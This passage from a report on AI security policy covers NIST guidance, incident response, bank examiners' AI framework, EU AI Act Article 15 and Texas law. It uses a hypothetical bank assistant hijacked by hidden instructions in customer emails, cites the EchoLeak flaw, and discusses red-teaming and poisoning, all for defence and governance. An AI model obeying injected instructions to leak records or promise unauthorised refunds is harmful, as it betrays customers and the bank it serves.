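The other conditions are also hard to meet. Paraphrases of a malicious email may still work after the original is blocked, and further fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safeguards. The bank can check for this by saving every successful attack and retrying it after each update.

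New attacks also become possible when the bank adds a tool or the supplier lets the model read longer prompts. Majumdar and Chavan prove that defenders can still block each attack eventually, but may never reach a day when they have blocked them all. For example, if the list of attacks is endless and defenders block one a day in order, attack 1,000 stops working on day 1,000, but a criminal needs only one working attack and can still use attack 1,001.

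This result supports NIST's practical advice better than Vassilev's theorem does. NIST recommends continuous updates, red teams that look for new attacks, and what it calls operational resilience, which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments likewise suggest that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

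According to Vassilev, the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The bank can also reduce what a successful attack is worth. An attacker could have stolen thousands of customers' records from the first version but can get at most an unauthorised refund from the second, and few criminals would spend months trying to get a refund.

### Responding to incidents

Even a well-tested assistant may fail, and NIST has less guidance for that situation. NIST Internal Report 8621, announced in November 2026, gives the findings of a May workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST lists these areas for future work: updating its general guide to incident response (SP 800-61), helping model developers prepare, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

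Suppose a customer complains that a bank's AI assistant promised her a refund that the bank refuses to pay. To find out what happened, investigators need her message, the full prompt, the records the software retrieved and the exact version of the model. The bank may have deleted the prompt to protect customers' privacy, and the model's supplier may have since replaced the model. If a hidden instruction caused the promise, it may also work against every other bank that uses the model, but it is unclear whether the bank or the supplier should warn them.

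NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the workshop, describes two planned workstreams. The first will update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the second will make recommendations about misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. A refund that an attacker induced would belong to the first. If the model made up the refund without an attacker's involvement, the error would be a malfunction, but far too small to be a priority for the second. The bank would not know which had occurred when it began investigating.

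### Whether the guidance reduces harm

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without penalty from NIST. This flexibility can be justified because a bank's AI assistant and a traffic-sign camera need different tests. But it also allows the companies least inclined to test their systems to skip testing. Other bodies can give the guidance more force. For example, a customer can write it into a contract, or a bank's supervisor can ask about it.

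Almost four years after the AI RMF, NIST has completed neither of the documents meant to turn its security outcomes into priorities and controls. The profile began as a preliminary draft because NIST publishes early drafts to get comments and participants in its own workshop warned against too much detail. Those reasons do not explain why the predictive overlay appears to have missed its June date, or why NIST chose to begin with predictive AI when workshop participants were asking about agents.

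Small firms have the most reason to object to the overlay. NIST drafted it assuming that organisations have already adopted the "moderate" set of SP 800-53 controls, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. The outline might add up to 59 items, although some are already in the moderate set. If a small bank needed two days for each of the 59, one employee would spend about half a working year on them. NIST says organisations apply the controls as needed, and it has asked whether it should change its starting assumption. However, deciding which controls to leave out takes expertise that a small bank may not have.

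*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives some support to these complaints. Experts discussing the use of AI for cyber defence told GAO that outdated frameworks, cost and a shortage of AI skills were obstacles for organisations. That use belongs to the Defend area of NIST's draft profile, so their answers are only indirect evidence about securing an assistant.

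The most serious criticism is that nobody has measured whether organisations that follow the guidance suffer less harm. The AI RMF's section on effectiveness lists the benefits NIST expects, such as better processes for managing risk, clearer documentation and explicit decisions about whether to deploy a system. An organisation could achieve all of these and still have as many breaches as before. NIST encourages organisations to evaluate whether the framework has helped them, and says it intends to work with others to develop metrics and share the results.

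Measuring the guidance's effect on incidents would be difficult. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious AI incident each year and the guidance halves that rate. A one-year trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would work only if companies noticed and reported their incidents. It would first require better evidence collection and information sharing, which NIST lists as future work.

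Success rates in tests are much easier to measure. The hypothetical bank needed only 600 attempts on each version to find that its changes had cut unauthorised promises from 5% to 1.5%. NIST could ask a few dozen volunteer organisations to run such tests before and after adopting an overlay, using attackers who adapt to the new safeguards. NIST could then learn whether the controls make attacks harder before it finishes the series in 2027, though the tests would not prove that customers suffered less harm.

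## What bank examiners and laws require

NIST cannot penalise a company that ignores the AI RMF, but regulators and legislatures can hold companies accountable for the risks it covers. US bank examiners do this through inspections, and the EU does it by imposing duties on developers. Texas gives companies that follow NIST's guidance a defence in court.

### How examiners review a bank's AI

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework to help its bank examiners review how banks use AI, mainly generative AI and agents. The framework sets no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should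 look at how AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans or failed operations, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

The framework partly fills a gap that regulators left in April. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, updated the guidance on managing errors in banks' models. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Even for models the guidance covers, the agencies said they would not criticise a bank for departing from it, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported.

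Neither document therefore obliges the hypothetical bank to test the assistant that reads its customers' emails. But the OCC expects banks to run every activity safely, soundly and lawfully. If the assistant exposes customers' records, examiners can criticise the bank for weak controls without relying on any AI document. They can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to correct, and the OCC can take enforcement action over unsafe practices. The framework helps examiners recognise such problems. Banks can also use it to anticipate what examiners may ask about, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so a cautious bank will probably prepare answers.

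The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets the system act on its own, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Other possible factors include the sensitivity of the data, the system's permissions, and whether the bank can reverse a mistake. By these standards, the first version of the bank's assistant, which can access every customer's records, would rank as riskier than the second.

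The framework's sixteen components include privacy, cybersecurity, suppliers and testing. According to Morrison Foerster, nearly everything in them is something a bank "may" do:

- On privacy, a bank may consider for each use what data the system needs, how long to keep it and what the supplier does with it. It may review the answers when the model, supplier, data or purpose changes. A related part on data governance extends to prompts, outputs and logs, which could include stored chats like those DeepSeek left exposed.
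- On cybersecurity, a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface. That suits the EchoLeak flaw, in which the attacker used access that Copilot already had.
- The OCC groups supplier risk with testing and audit, under evidence that controls keep working. A bank that licenses a model would need some of that evidence from the supplier, and separate guidance from 2023 leaves the bank responsible for work it hands to others.
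- How often and how rigorously a bank tests may depend on how much the use matters, as may the testers' independence.

None of this sets a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks. An examiner could ask how the bank chose its own limits, but could not cite a number in the framework that the bank had failed to meet.

In the pages that set out the framework's purpose and principles, the OCC cites a statute, an executive order and its own April guidance, but no NIST document. Banks get NIST's ideas more directly through the Treasury. The Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts general federal guidelines into 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. A questionnaire helps each bank determine how far it has adopted AI, so it can set aside objectives that do not yet apply.

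State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, either alongside federal regulators or instead of them, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers for AI.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Under Article 15, developers must design high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their use, and must declare the accuracy in the instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains. The article lists several threats that also appear in NIST's taxonomy. Where appropriate, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

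- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which the Act defines as tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks;
- flaws in the model.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural robustness, such as coping with data unlike the training data, from robustness against an attacker. A developer needs to test both, because a system with natural robustness can still be vulnerable to attack.

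Prompt injection is missing from the list. It might count as an adversarial example, although EchoLeak worked on a model that read the email correctly. "Confidentiality attacks" is a better fit if the attacker is after secret data.

The bigger limit is which systems count as high-risk. These are systems for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, and setting prices for life and health insurance, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The hypothetical insurer's pricing model would be covered, but its claims assistant and the bank's email assistant probably would not. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval rules that are meant to take the Act's requirements into account.

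None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were not ready.

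Those standards matter because Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. *Article 15*, by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests how a developer could demonstrate compliance, using yes-or-no items such as whether the developer has documented error rates and whether it has completed robustness tests. A developer whose model failed every robustness test could truthfully answer "yes" to the second. The law itself requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, so that developer should still be in breach, but an authority would have to decide what was appropriate.

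For most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system before selling it, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. For banks and other financial firms, that authority will generally be their existing financial supervisor. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the compliance site myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

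### The defence in Texas law

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to almost anyone who does business in Texas or develops or deploys AI there, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing that includes simulated attacks, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review process. Only for internal review must the company also have substantially complied with "the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025) or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

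Some lawyers describe the defence more broadly. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* appears to treat substantial compliance with NIST's framework as enough by itself, and Haynes Boone's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* also describes a safe harbour for companies that follow the profile. The statute's grammar supports the narrower reading, under which the company must also have found the violation itself. On that reading, a company that found the violation by attacking its own system would not need NIST's profile.

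It is also unclear what counts as substantial compliance with a list of more than 200 suggestions. A court might find that a company complied if it took 150 minor actions but skipped the security tests, or it might ask whether the company had addressed the risk that caused the violation. A careful company would record which actions it took and why it left out the others.

The defence has little to do with privacy and cybersecurity. Most of the law's restrictive provisions apply to state bodies and healthcare providers, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*. The bans that reach private companies mainly concern deliberate misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. A company whose assistant leaked customer letters by accident would not normally violate them, so it would not need the defence. The same bill, Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*,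 also extends a duty in Texas privacy law to AI. A company that processes personal data for another company must help that company secure the data that an AI system collects, stores or processes. But that duty is in a different part of the code from the NIST defence.

A company has 60 days to correct an alleged violation before it faces penalties. Greenberg Traurig puts these at $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for continuing violations.

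| | OCC framework | Article 15 | Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | No bank; it guides examiners | Developers of high-risk systems for the EU market | Almost anyone using or building AI in Texas |
| What a company must show | Sound control of its existing risks | Suitable accuracy, robustness and security, including against the listed attacks | Nothing in advance; if accused, that it meets the conditions of a defence |
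| Who checks | OCC examiners | Usually the developer first, then national authorities | The attorney general |
| What failure costs | Criticism or enforcement action if a practice is unsafe or unlawful | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 a day |

### Whether the duties should be binding

Supporters of binding duties argue that companies do not bear the full cost of their failures. Suppose the insurer has a 4% chance each year of a leak that would cost its customers $5 million and the insurer $500,000. A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year would halve that chance and prevent $110,000 of expected harm a year. Only $10,000 of that would be the insurer's own loss, so an insurer that considered only its own losses would not buy the safeguard. A $2 million fine for each leak would raise the insurer's expected savings to $50,000, enough to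 cover the safeguard. If regulators learned of only one leak in five, the fine would have to be $10 million. Customers cannot easily protect themselves, since they may not know that an AI system reads their letters.

Lawsuits can also make companies pay for harm. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies left large gaps in coverage. But there were presumably few such cases in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The increase is weak evidence that the threat of lawsuits has made companies more careful.

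Supporters of binding duties also worry that voluntary supervision is weakening. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

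Defenders of voluntary guidance reply that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that US bank regulators have taken this position, but argues that banks must still face the risks. The EU's experience partly supports the regulators, because legislators had to postpone Article 15 before it applied to anyone. But voluntary guidance can be slow too, and NIST has not finished its security overlays. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use without waiting for new rules.

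Another argument for flexibility is that companies facing penalties may concentrate on producing the right documents, as the Fraunhofer checklist would allow. Compliance also costs small firms more relative to their size. The OCC tells its examiners to take a community bank's size and complexity into account, which is harder to do in a statute.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) wrote in October that supervisors interpreted and applied guidance on models and suppliers inconsistently, and that the resulting uncertainty was a barrier to adopting AI. The association has an interest in lighter supervision. Its complaint is still some evidence that guidance affects what banks do, though not that it prevents harm.

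It is too early to compare results. The OCC's framework is a month old, the Texas law has been in force for eleven months, and Article 15 will not apply for another year. Fast change is a stronger argument against rules that prescribe particular safeguards, which may stop working, than against a duty to test a system and disclose the results, because testers can adopt new attacks without waiting for a new law. Such a duty would still need rules about how hard testers must try, because a system can look much safer against old attacks than against new ones, as happened in CAISI's hijacking tests.
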